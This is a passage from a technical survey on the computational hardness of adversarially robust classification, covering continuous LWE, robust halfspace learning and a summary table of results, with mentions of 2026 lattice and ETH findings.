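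*Continuous LWE* presents this result as an answer to Bubeck and colleagues' question of whether their task is hard for all efficient algorithms. Strictly, it settles a close variant, because the theorem covers evenly spaced pancakes rather than pancakes at the zeros of Hermite polynomials, and evenly spaced pancakes match the Gaussian moments only approximately.

The variant also applies to robust classification. Examples with z near 0 can form class 0 and those with z near 1/2 class 1, so that the pancakes of class 1 lie halfway between those of class 0. If z were random, both classes would be Gaussian. The proof extends to k perpendicular hidden directions by replacing them one at a time with Gaussian directions. An algorithm that detects the total change must detect at least one of these steps, each of which is a problem with a single hidden direction. With k proportional to d, the distance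 between the classes is of order √k/γ, which is constant when γ is about 2√d.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, later found a direct reduction from ordinary LWE. The reduction has no quantum step, so the hardness holds even if lattice problems are hard only for classical computers. They also proved hardness for γ = d^c with any constant c > 0, by starting from LWE with a secret that has few nonzero entries and assuming only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm. Wider spacing allows more robustness, and combining their result with the step to many directions gives a radius of order d^(1/2 − c). This radius nearly matches the product bound for statistical query algorithms, and under this assumption the hardness applies to all efficient algorithms.

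The problem becomes easy if the pancakes are too widely spaced. *Continuous LWE* gives an algorithm that detects the small difference between the variance along w and the variance in other directions. It takes time exponential in γ², which is polynomial in d once γ² falls to order log d.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in only slightly more than polynomial time. It does not affect the hardness of continuous LWE, because it applies only to structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that practical encryption schemes use structured lattices because their algebraic symmetries save space and time. The new algorithm exploits one such structure, the power-of-two cyclotomic ring.

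The reductions to continuous LWE start from arbitrary lattices or from ordinary LWE, neither of which has this structure, so an algorithm that works only on structured lattices leaves the worst case as hard as before. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical foundations of cryptography based on them. However, a robust-learning task built from a structured version of LWE could lose its protection against quantum algorithms.

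### Halfspaces with noisy labels

All of these tasks use specially constructed data. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) instead studies halfspaces with arbitrary input distributions and arbitrary label noise. The learner is proper, meaning it must output a halfspace.

For halfspaces, robustness is equivalent to having a margin. Let the labels y be −1 and +1, and let the halfspace predict the sign of w·x. An adversary who can perturb x by at most r in the maximum norm can change the score w·x by at most r·Σ|wᵢ|. If the weights are scaled so that Σ|wᵢ| = 1, the adversary fails when the margin y·(w·x) exceeds r. The robust error is therefore the share of examples with margin at most r. The same holds for the Euclidean norm if w has length 1. Results from the much older study of learning with a margin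 thus carry over to robust learning.

Matching the best robust error exactly is intractable, so Diakonikolas and colleagues relax the goal. The learner has to be robust only at radius (1 − ν)r, and its error may be up to 1 + δ times that of the best halfspace at radius r, plus ε. Their algorithm relies on an online learner that updates its halfspace after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace separates all the examples with margin r.

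1. The algorithm picks a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong at radius (1 − ν)r, and gives it to the online learner.
2. If the current error is more than 1 + δ times the best possible, the best halfspace gets the chosen example right with probability at least δ/2. Otherwise, the current halfspace is already good enough.
3. After at most M such lucky choices, the online learner has used up its mistakes and its halfspace is good enough. The algorithm doesn't know which choices were lucky, so it repeats the whole process about (4/δ)^M times and keeps the best halfspace.

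For inputs with Euclidean norm at most 1, M is of order 1/(ν²r²), so with ν and δ fixed, the running time is exponential in 1/r² but polynomial in d. For the maximum norm, with coordinates between −1 and 1, M gains a factor of log d, and the running time becomes d to a power of order 1/r².

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper learner for the maximum norm can substantially improve this exponent when ν is small. The hypothesis concerns formulas made of many conditions, each on three true-or-false variables. It states that it takes exponential time to distinguish formulas whose conditions can all be met at once from those in which at least some constant fraction of the conditions fails, whatever values the variables take.

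That assumption turned out to be false. It implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that deciding exactly whether a formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that an OpenAI model refuted the ordinary hypothesis in October 2026. The lower bound for halfspaces therefore no longer rules out any learner. The refutation does not provide a faster learner, because the lower bound's proof turns learners into satisfiability algorithms and not the reverse. It also has no practical effect on formulas of realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions.

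Robust halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time when the noise is less harmful. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms for data that some halfspace separates robustly, and for such data with randomly flipped labels. But it also cites a result that, for boundaries given by quadratic polynomials, robust learning under the maximum norm is intractable even without noise. Ordinary learning is easy for this natural class, so the difficulty comes from the robustness requirement.

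### Comparison of the results

The table gives the radius at which a robust classifier exists. In every row but the last, the radius is measured in Euclidean distance and the inputs have length of order √d.

| Task | Radius | Assumption | Algorithms excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace, 2018 theorem | Any constant | None | Efficient SQ algorithms |
| Hidden subspace, product bound | Nearly √d | None | Efficient SQ algorithms |
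| Gaussian inputs with noisy labels, profile K | Up to order 1/K | None | SQ algorithms with complexity below d^Ω(K²/ε²) |
| Encoded random function | Order √d | None | All efficient classifiers, even with full knowledge of the task |
| Encoded trapdoor generator | Order √d | Quadratic residuosity | All efficient classical algorithms |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | Order √d | One-way functions exist | All efficient algorithms |
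| Codewords and their complements | Order d^(1/4) | Learning parity with noise is hard at rates of order 1/√d | All efficient algorithms |
| Evenly spaced pancakes, many directions | Constant | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | All efficient algorithms, including quantum ones |
| The same with wider spacing | d^(1/2 − c) for any constant c > 0 | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm | All efficient algorithms |
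| Halfspaces with arbitrary noise | r in the maximum norm, coordinates between −1 and 1 | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted | None; previously proper learners much faster than d^(1/r²) |
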